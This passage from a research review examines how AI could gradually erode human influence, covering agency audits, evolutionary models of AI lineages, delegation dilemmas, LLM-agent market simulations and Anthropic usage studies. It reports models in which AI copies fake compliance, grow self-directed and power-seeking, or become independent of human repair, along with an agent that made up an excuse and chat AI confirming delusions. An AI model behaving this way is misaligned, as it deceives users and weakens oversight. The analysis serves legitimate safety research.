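In June 2026 Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which would examine what happens to human decision-making when an organisation uses a new AI model in a particular setting. Developers and governments already test new models for other risks, such as whether they could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Governments, companies and researchers could all run agency audits.

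Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Unlike the coalition counts, these measures change when officials rubber-stamp the AI's advice. But a low override rate can mean either that officials have stopped thinking or that the advice is good. If an AI gives bad advice in 5 cases out of 100 and officials override 5 cases, they may have caught every mistake or none. An auditor could test whether officials catch mistakes by adding recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

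Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Auditors could switch off a tax office's AI for a week and count the cases staff can still decide. This would be far more informative than a written promise to keep people involved.

### Helping people as insurance

AI systems might also keep serving people even if no one could make them. Hendrycks expected competition to favour AI agents that deceive and gather power. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, looked for conditions under which competition would instead favour systems that help people.

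In their model, AI systems "reproduce" when their owners or the systems themselves run more copies in the next cycle of training and deployment. A lineage is a group of copies that share a policy, such as a model family. Each copy is either self-directed, putting all its resources into making more copies, or aligned, spending some of those resources on a service to people. "Aligned" here describes only a system's behaviour, not its goals.

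Copies in the same lineage share software and data centres, so one failure can hit all of them at once. People then choose which copies to restore. If they favour those that have been helpful, helping people acts as insurance for the lineage, which gives up something in normal times and gets help after a disaster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy leaves the following number of copies in the next cycle:

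| | Normal cycle (probability 0.8) | Shared failure (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.62 |
| Aligned | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 |

Self-directed copies do better on average, but growth compounds, so one bad cycle can undo several good ones. For example, after four normal cycles and one failure, a lineage that starts with 100 copies ends with 160 if all copies are self-directed, 506 if all are aligned, and 541 if 71% are aligned.

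That 71% is the best possible mix. If a fraction f of the copies are aligned, long-run growth per cycle is

growth = 0.8 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

The first term falls as f rises because aligned copies grow more slowly in normal times. The second term rises because aligned copies recover better. The two effects balance at f = 0.32 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.71. Over many cycles, lineages near this mix outgrow the others, although nobody has chosen it.

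The insurance loses its value as AI systems learn to recover by themselves. If aligned copies still recover at 1.0 but self-directed copies improve from 0.1, the best aligned share is 60% when self-directed copies reach 0.2, 46% at 0.3, and 27% at 0.4. At 0.5 or above, the best aligned share is zero, so a lineage that helps nobody grows fastest.

Lo and Zhao's general formula explains this pattern. If people help only aligned copies, and only after failures, then

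aligned share = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (self-repair ÷ human help)

where p is the chance of a failure and c is the fraction of normal growth that helping people costs. A result below zero means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. In the example p is 0.2 and c is 0.25, so alignment disappears when copies can do as much of the repair as people do.

Lo and Zhao illustrate their own thresholds with rarer failures, setting p at 0.02 and c at 0.10. The aligned share can then be at most 20%, even if AI systems depend entirely on people for repairs. It falls to zero once self-repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide. Their formula also implies that, with no self-repair, competition would favour no alignment unless people helped more than about 86% of aligned copies and fewer than 14% of self-directed ones.

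AI systems could become less dependent on people in two ways. First, a lineage could invest in its own repair capacity. If this yields more recovery than helping people does for the same sacrifice of growth, the model predicts that the lineage will abruptly switch its whole insurance budget to self-repair. Second, the number of copies could grow. If people can repair only so much, doubling the number of copies halves the help each one gets, which weakens the incentive to be helpful even if the technology doesn't change.

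The result depends partly on copies in a lineage acting independently, so that some are aligned while others are not. If all the copies act alike in each cycle, the lineage does best by being either fully aligned or fully self-directed. In the invented example, full alignment is then best only until self-directed copies can recover at about 0.32, whereas with independent copies alignment fades out gradually by 0.5. Identical copies that run under one operator's instructions may be closer to the case where all copies act alike.

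Researchers could measure some of these quantities. A company could roughly estimate c by comparing the earnings of a model that turns down harmful work with those of a model that accepts it. Incident records could show how much of a recovery was automatic. The chance of a shared failure is much harder to estimate. Lo and Zhao define it as a failure that wipes out every copy that nobody restores, and they have no record of such an event.

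They drew 400,000 random combinations of values from illustrative ranges instead of estimating the values. In only 2.4% of the combinations, competition favoured enough alignment for human numbers to keep growing as AI became more abundant. That share rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent failures, accurate targeting, a low cost of helping and a low required level of alignment all at once. The share varies so much with the assumptions that it is of little use for predicting what will happen.

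When people also gave the copies they favoured extra resources in normal times, worth 20% of normal growth, the figure rose from 2.4% to 36.4%. If the extra reward for being aligned covers the full cost of alignment, competition favours complete alignment however rare failures are. Buying from developers whose systems behave well may therefore matter more than deciding whom to rescue after a disaster.

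### Who pays for the checking

Telling helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit from the work of those who do. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who check before helping and those who help indiscriminately. If everyone shares equally in the benefits of aligned AI, the people who check are always worse off than those who don't, so checking dies out, and the incentive for AI systems to be aligned disappears with it.

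If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, whether checking spreads depends on how many people already check. Suppose checking lowers a person's payoff by 2, and people who check get twice as much from aligned AI as those who don't. When enough people check that each checker gets 10 from aligned AI and everyone else gets 5, the advantage of 5 exceeds the 2 lost by checking, so checking spreads. When so few check that each checker gets only 3, the advantage is 1.5, which is less than 2, so checking declines further.

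This result comes from how much of the benefit of checking stays private, which researchers could estimate in some markets. A hospital that tests its diagnostic software protects its own patients, so most of the benefit is private. A newspaper reader who avoids sites full of false AI-written stories mainly improves the market for others. In the model, though, checking spreads or declines depending on whether people who check leave more descendants than people who don't, and institutions can respond much faster than that. For example, a government can tax everyone to pay for an inspection agency. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions.

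People may die out even if some alignment survives. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned AI activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity shrinks it. They ran 1,000 simulations with the same settings and starting point, in which AI systems could repair themselves and human help grew with the population. In 52% of the runs, alignment rose enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. The runs differed only in when failures happened, and more early failures gave people more time. Population size is a crude measure of human influence, because a large population could still have no say in anything.

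A short appendix on human independence is closer to gradual disempowerment. People can rely on AI, which is more productive in normal times, or keep the ability to manage without it, which protects them when AI fails. In the model, the share of people who keep some independence rises in proportion to the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of growth they give up. Suppose independence reduces growth by 30% and there are 50 AI generations in a human one. If AI fails in 1% of its generations, everyone keeps some independence. If it fails in 0.2%, only about 32% do, which is less than the 40% that people need to control AI systems in Lo and Zhao's example.

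More reliable AI can therefore leave people less able to control it, without anyone deciding to give up control. Organisations can observe this now, unlike shared failures across a lineage. They could record how many staff can still do a job during an outage, and whether that number falls as outages become rarer.

Stricter control also has limits. If people restrict copies that they judge to be self-directed, some copies may pass as aligned when they aren't, and people will mistakenly penalise some that are. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where people misjudge a tenth of copies, genuine compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. With a smaller penalty, copies do better by ignoring the rules, and with a larger one, they do better by faking compliance.

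### Delegating because others do

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models competitive delegation and describes five ways of using AI. The most careful users accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves. Others develop ideas with the AI over several rounds, check finished output before using it, or check only when the stakes are high. The least careful accept whatever the AI produces unless a mistake is obvious.

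Hila, of the University of Texas at Austin, treats the choice between responsible use and simple delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly although everyone would do better by cooperating. Take two consultancies with invented profits:

| | Rival checks AI work | Rival delegates without checking |
|---|---|---|
| We check | 3 | 1 |
| We delegate without checking | 4 | 2 |

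Whatever the rival does, delegating earns one more. Both firms therefore delegate and earn 2, when both could have earned 3 by checking.

This result follows entirely from the order of the four payoffs, which Hila assumes and does not measure. If clients noticed the errors and left, delegating might earn less than checking, and there would be no dilemma. A regulator could also change the payoffs by fining firms for unchecked work. The fine would have to cost the firm more than 1 on average, so if auditors catch one case in four, it must be more than 4.

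Researchers could measure the payoffs in a profession where firms that check AI work compete with firms that don't, by comparing their profits and lost clients. Measuring the payoffs for the whole economy may not be possible. Researchers would also need to allow for the possibility that better-run firms are more likely to check. The same data would test step 4 of the argument for gradual disempowerment, which holds that competition makes delegation hard to refuse.

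Hila describes three possible outcomes. In "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because everyone else is faster. In a mixed outcome, a lasting minority keeps checking. In the third, institutions set rules on disclosing AI use and tracing sources. Hila thinks lock-in is more likely where people only observe each other's behaviour, and careful use is more likely where they discuss what is acceptable. The model does not predict which outcome will occur, because that depends on people's dispositions, their contact with each other and the rules they face.

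To explain why lock-in persists, Hila adapts an equation from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies can keep their lead:

value of delegating = quality ÷ effort + gain from doing what others do

Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose a delegated report takes one hour and is 90% correct, while a checked one takes four hours and is 95% correct. Ignoring the gain from doing what others do, each option's score is its quality divided by the hours it takes, so delegating scores 0.90 and checking scores 0.24. If widespread delegation cut the quality of delegated work to 60%, delegating would still score 0.60, and people would keep doing it.

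Dividing quality by effort may make lock-in look more likely than it is. A client who needs one correct contract would not accept four contracts that are each 60% correct. The formula suits routine work, where errors do little harm, much better than it suits medicine or law. Researchers could test the assumption about quality by recording error rates in offices as AI use spreads, including how many errors staff catch before the work goes out.

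MIT describes another economic model that could explain why quality might fall. When AI gives good answers, people put less effort into learning, and the shared knowledge that depended on this effort shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave society better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good, and there may be a tipping point below which shared knowledge does not recover. The harm arises because people don't consider how their own learning benefits others. A test of the model would have to show that general knowledge declines where people use very accurate AI, and that people's own learning, rather than something else, had sustained it.

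### Simulations with fixed rules

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors follow set rules and researchers observe the overall pattern. It can handle more variety than an equation, but its agents, unlike those in simulations run with language models, do only what their rules allow.

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) simulated four types of agent: cooperators, defectors, free riders who exploit others' efforts, and "super-reciprocators" who amplify cooperation. Across 157,097 iterations, cooperation lasted only when resource availability reached at least 6 on the simulation's own scale. Sparse populations tended to form a consensus, while crowded ones broke into competing groups. The agents' "alignment", a measure of how far their behaviour converged, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

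None of the four types represents people, so the simulation cannot show whether AI agents reduce human agency. The author's post about the study, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, makes that connection by comparing the agents' loss of variety to hiring software that filters applicants by fixed criteria and leaves less room for human judgement. Hiring software may well have this effect, but only studies of hiring could show it. The threshold of 6 has no equivalent outside the program, so nobody could measure whether a real economy has crossed it.

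A simulation of human influence would need at least two kinds of actor, people and AI systems, and a decision that either could make. Some existing models combine people with simple artificial agents, and researchers have tested such combinations with real participants. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which a small number of bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate across a network. In repeated games, a few players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones. Models with fixed-rule agents produce similar results, which is some evidence that these models capture something real about small groups.

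Han and colleagues also explain why these results are hard to extend to a whole society. Real AI systems differ widely, people in different countries respond to them differently, and the law changes as the technology does. Most models assume that artificial agents act independently, but one company may control many of them. If a few simple bots can steer a group towards cooperation, a company with many coordinated agents might steer it in another direction. Han and colleagues therefore list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and propose studying this in experiments with repeated interaction.

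The simulation in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) does include a person. It compares what a person and an AI achieve together with what the better of the two achieves alone. The pair did not do better under any setting, even when the person lost no skill by using AI. It did better only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that let the person's ability increase the value of the AI's contribution.

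The model's structure therefore determines the answer. The same is true of a simple average. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, no weighted average of the two figures can exceed 80%. Real teams can do better than either member alone, for instance when the person knows things that the AI does not. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and Di Santi and Florida cite a review of experiments in which teams often fell short of the better member.

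Their more useful contribution is a measure of skill loss that does not depend on the simulation. People take a test at intervals with the AI switched off, and

drift = (later score − earlier score) ÷ time between tests

If doctors who use AI read 85% of scans correctly without it one year and 81% the next, the drift is −4 points a year. An employer could measure this now, ideally alongside a comparison group that does not use AI, since the scans may have become harder or the doctors busier. The employer could also use the results to check whether its staff can still take back decisions it has delegated to AI.

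## Experiments with simulated societies and markets of AI agents

Researchers can also fill a simulation with language-model agents instead of agents that follow fixed rules. Each agent is a copy of a large language model that reads a description of its situation and chooses an action in ordinary words, so it can bargain, break a promise or propose a law without being programmed to. This is close to the simulated civilisations Douglas asked for. But because the models are trained on human writing, it is hard to tell what a result is evidence of.

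### How researchers build one

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all copies of the same model, play fishermen who share a lake. Their instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fish do not recover.

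If five agents each take 10 tons a month, they leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tons they would take.

The researchers measured the survival rate, the share of runs in which the lake lasts 12 months. They changed one thing at a time to see its effect. Letting the agents talk, for example, reduced overfishing by 21%.

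Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of 15 runs, and most models did not survive any.

### Testbeds and sandbox economies

GovSim is a testbed with simulated fish, and anyone can rerun it with different rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents make real trades. Building one deliberately is meant to put a boundary around the agents' market, so that a crash there doesn't damage the ordinary economy. Testbeds and sandbox economies are easy to confuse because *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) also uses "sandbox" for a simulated economy in which governments could try out a tax reform before introducing it.

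Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify sandbox economies by whether someone designed them and by how permeable their boundary is. Giving the agents their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision, would make the boundary less permeable. A completely sealed market would be useless, since the agents could not buy anything for anyone. The researchers expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless the current course changes. No single actor can prevent this, because permeability results from many separate choices about where agents may trade. That makes it a structural problem by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

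### Kings and laws in the fishery

Whether agents preserve a shared resource depends partly on who holds power, and newer models do not always do better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a common pool. When the agents were equals, GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going in all five runs, but o4-mini did so in only two. Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything the others had left. With a king, GPT-5 failed in all five runs and o3 kept the pool going in two, while GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, still did so in all five.

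Borah's agents share equally in whatever they leave in the pool, so they benefit from restraint immediately, whereas GovSim's agents earn only from what they catch. GPT-4o's perfect score among equals therefore does not mean that it had improved since GovSim.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws for the fishery as short computer programs, which the simulation enforced if a majority voted for them. The eight models dated from 2025 and 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and small versions of GPT-5.4. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, all agents survived all 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 of 40 runs with them. That gain could be chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the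 lake could not feed all five agents, laws saved only one community in 40.

Agents often proposed to expel members so that the others could live, then voted the proposals down. Rehm varied what the ballot showed for one such law. The law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Voters who saw the full program, including the line that removed a member, voted much the same way. Adding one sentence to the instructions had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest.

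If AI agents ever vote on people's behalf, whoever writes the ballot and the instructions may have more influence than the people the agents represent. This is a form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. Because the swing was so large, experimenters should also repeat any such result under several wordings before treating it as a fact about the models.

### Buying and selling through agents

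*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft, simulates a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer has an agent that shops for them, and each business has an agent that replies on its behalf. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. The agents can search, send messages, make offers and pay.

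Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare, the value of a complete order minus its price. If the dishes a customer wants normally cost $15, the simulation values the order at $30. A customer who gets everything for $12 gains $18, and one who wants outdoor seating but pays $12 at a restaurant without it loses $12. They compared the agents' purchases with the best possible ones and with those made by simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest restaurant that serves the dishes.

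When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Welfare also fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three.

In such a market, a business would gain more by answering faster than by cooking better food. This is a small example of structural risk, because one restaurant that refused to compete on speed would not change the incentive. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Microsoft has released the code, so a researcher could easily check this.

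In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded the employees' real belongings without consulting them again. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the four versions. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead.

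For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with a median price of $12. This partly supports Kulveit's worry that a cheap AI representative cannot protect its owner against a stronger one, although the losses were modest and nobody was trying to exploit anyone.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as other people rated theirs. But only 28 participants had each model once in the mixed markets, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a real ability to tell the difference. The finding about instructions is more relevant to human influence. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or sales, so which model people got mattered more than what they asked it to do.

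### When agents stand in for people

Some of these experiments study AI agents themselves. A test of whether shopping agents accept the first offer needs models and rules like those in actual use, but the agents don't have to behave like people. Other experiments use agents as substitutes for people, and these need evidence that the agents behave like the people they represent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have used AgentSociety, a large simulated society of AI agents, to study political polarisation, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. It recommends treating such results as hypotheses, or as trial runs for field experiments.

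*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in a repeated cooperation game. The groups reached similar overall levels of cooperation, but the agents varied less than people and reacted differently when others cooperated or cheated. A simulation can therefore match the overall level of cooperation for the wrong reasons, and may then give wrong results when conditions change. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) reports that discussions written by language models took directions that never appeared in the human groups' data.

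Adding more agents does not solve this. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches its scale by replacing the language model with a model that imitates it and needs less compute. The researchers compared the two models in a network of 10,000 agents. The comparison shows that the models agree, but it does not show that either resembles people.

Agents may also repeat stories from their training text. Overfishing is a textbook example of how shared resources collapse, so a model may already have learned the expected outcome. GovSim's three scenarios have the same arithmetic, yet the models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is simpler to reason about, but familiarity could also explain the difference. Borah tried to limit the problem by defining a king only by when he moves and what he may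 take, with no name, age or personality. Agents acting for real people can also slip into a role, as when one in Project Deal explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place.

A cheap safeguard is to have people play the same game in separate groups, as 216 participants did for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). This would show whether the agents are good substitutes for people, but not whether people keep their influence when they share a group with AI. GovSim and the Magentic Marketplace can't show that either, because they include no people.

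### Putting people and agents in the same group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring that loss. Groups of 24 players, some of them AI agents, spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. In each round the platform paired players at random, then showed them each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. Over time the groups settled on shared ways of describing the shape.

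Agents supplied 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary when they made up a third of the players, and all of its concepts when they made up three quarters. Human-led groups described a sitting rabbit, while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares. Members of the groups with three quarters agents agreed with each other slightly more than members of all-human groups did, so a researcher who measured only agreement would have missed that people had lost their influence over the vocabulary.

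The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open-weight model. A smaller version of the model had less influence, which suggests that stronger models could have more. But nothing was at stake in the game, and people may defend their words harder when they care about them.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips for money in groups of three. In one game an AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested offers, in another it commented on offers the players drafted, and in the third it could bargain for them. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. The AI that suggested offers was the favourite of 44% of players, and the one that could bargain for them was the favourite of only 19%. Yet groups earned significantly more only when they could let the AI bargain. With the other two kinds of help, people changed or ignored good suggestions.

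People therefore gave up money to keep control, and under competition those who delegated would have an advantage. But delegation also raised the earnings of players who did not delegate by 21.6%, because the AI made offers that benefited both sides. So in this game, refusing to delegate cost less than the usual account of competitive delegation implies.

### A direct test of disempowerment

These experiments do not show whether people who have delegated decisions to AI agents can still change the outcome or take those decisions back. The design below, with illustrative settings, would test both.

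Groups of four people manage a fishery like GovSim's for real money, over 40 rounds:

1. In rounds 1–10, every group sets its own catch.
2. In rounds 11–30, researchers assign each group at random to one of three levels of delegation. People decide alone, or agents decide subject to a human veto, or agents decide without one. People can send their agents messages at any time.
3. Before round 31, each group votes on whether to take its decisions back, at the cost of a tenth of its later earnings. In one group in five the vote stands. The others take back control however they voted, so that researchers can distinguish people who don't want control from people who can no longer use it.

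Once in each stage, the researchers change what the participants want, for instance by paying them a bonus for fish left in the lake. They don't tell the agents. Human influence is then

influence = actual change in the catch ÷ change that would best serve the new goal

If the bonus changes the best catch from 50 tons to 30 and the group moves to 40, it scores 50%. A group whose agents go straight to 30 after a message from their owners scores 100%, even though no person chose the catch. The score can therefore stay level while AI use rises.

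*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* suggests a stricter measure: how much people can still secure whatever the AI says. Researchers could estimate it by having the agents pursue a different goal in a few late rounds and recording how much people still earn. The paper also gives a reason to run long sessions. In its worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval gains nothing by encouraging reliance if the interaction lasts 15 rounds, but does gain if it lasts 16. The threshold depends on the example's settings, but a short experiment could miss the effect.

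If the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, influence will fall as delegation rises, and groups that delegated will do worse after taking back control than groups that never gave it up. Finding no difference on either measure would count against the argument. The experiment could also show half of the groups a rival's earnings and offer them a bonus for beating it. If these groups voted to take back control less often than the other groups, that would be evidence that competition makes delegation hard to reverse.

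The study would need about 63 groups at each of two levels of delegation, or 756 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the levels. That is feasible, since *To Mask or to Mirror* completed sessions with 187 groups of four, paying each person about £10 for 35 minutes. At that rate, payments for two-hour sessions would total about £26,000. *Deliberate Lab* (2025), a platform for live experiments with people and AI agents, could save much of the programming.

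Two hours is too short for people to lose skills they have built up over years. A housing cooperative or student union could run the same stages over a year with a small part of its real budget, if it capped what the agents could spend.

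## Measuring AI's effect on human influence with usage data

Researchers have four main kinds of record for studying how much people already leave to AI at work and at home, which experiments with small groups cannot show. None of these records was designed to measure human influence.

AI companies analyse conversations with their own products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude use by task and by how much the user leaves to the AI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Governments survey firms. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks them whether they use AI. Economists also study records from payroll companies, such as the American firm ADP.

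| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | What people ask Claude to do, and how closely they work with it | Other companies' models, and what people do after the conversation |
| OpenAI Signals | The topics and purposes of individuals' ChatGPT messages | Most use inside organisations |
| Government business surveys | How many firms say they use AI | Which decisions the firms have handed over |
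| Payroll records | Hiring, departures and pay | Why they changed, and how much say the remaining staff have |

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Payroll records could confirm that these firms hired fewer people, but not that AI was the reason.

### How much use replaces a person's work

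Anthropic sorts conversations into five patterns, and counts two as automation and three as augmentation. The automation patterns are "directive" use, in which someone hands over a task with little further discussion, and "feedback loops", such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The augmentation patterns are working through a task with Claude, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to check work.

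In January 2025, 56% of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation and 41% were automation. Automation was ahead by August, but augmentation led again by November, 52% to 45%, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. The trade publication PPC Land reports 53% augmentation for February 2026.

Businesses also build Claude into their own software through an API, which lets a program call the model. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, but the drop may not reflect much change in how businesses behave. This is because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, and each one gets its own label.

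OpenAI instead classifies a message as "asking" if the user wants information or advice, "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" if the user wants neither. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a 2025 study, reports that 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work messages, 56% were "doing". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are now more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it.

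These figures can't be combined with Anthropic's. Asking for a draft and then reworking it with the AI for an hour is "doing" in OpenAI's terms but may count as augmentation in Anthropic's. Neither company's categories show who made the decision. A manager who discusses a dismissal with Claude for an hour and adopts its view has probably given up more influence than one who dictates the content of an email and has Claude write it, yet the first conversation counts as augmentation and the second as automation.

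Delegation can also grow in other products while the figures for chat stay stable. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used an automated classifier to rate how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, mostly because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code.

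### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

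Users with more expertise in the task delegated more. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about 5 per instruction from a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so heavy delegation can be a sign that someone knows what they want.

However, counting decisions gives them all equal weight. A user who makes seven out of ten planning decisions may have left the most important one to Claude. The classifier also covers only sessions in which a person takes part, and it can't show whether anyone used the code.

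Even someone who makes all the plans may not know how the AI carried them out. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so some of their oversight now depends on what those tools show them.

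### The study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the most direct attempt to find disempowerment in usage data. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Douglas and Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

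Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell them that the land is degraded scrub, press them to put the economy ahead of a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after relying on GPS, counts as disempowerment only if the skill was essential to judging or acting well.

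A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment:

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
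| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

They also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. The potential for disempowerment appeared more often when these conditions were more severe.

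The sample came from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When tested against human raters, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe.

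Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts action distortion at 1 in 6,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

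Small errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion it reported would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Moderate and severe cases together were much more common, and they depended on the subject:

- **Relationships and lifestyle:** about 8% of conversations.
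- **Society and culture, and healthcare and wellness:** about 5% each.
- **Software development:** under 1%, although it made up about 40% of all use.

In the relationship cases, users often asked for complete messages to send to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Some returned to say they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers counted such signs of actual harm separately and found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the AI.

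The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI. The researchers could not separate these possible causes.

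Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. They gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but not when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models directly on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Selecting the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often answers were disempowering.

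### What conversations cannot show about a society

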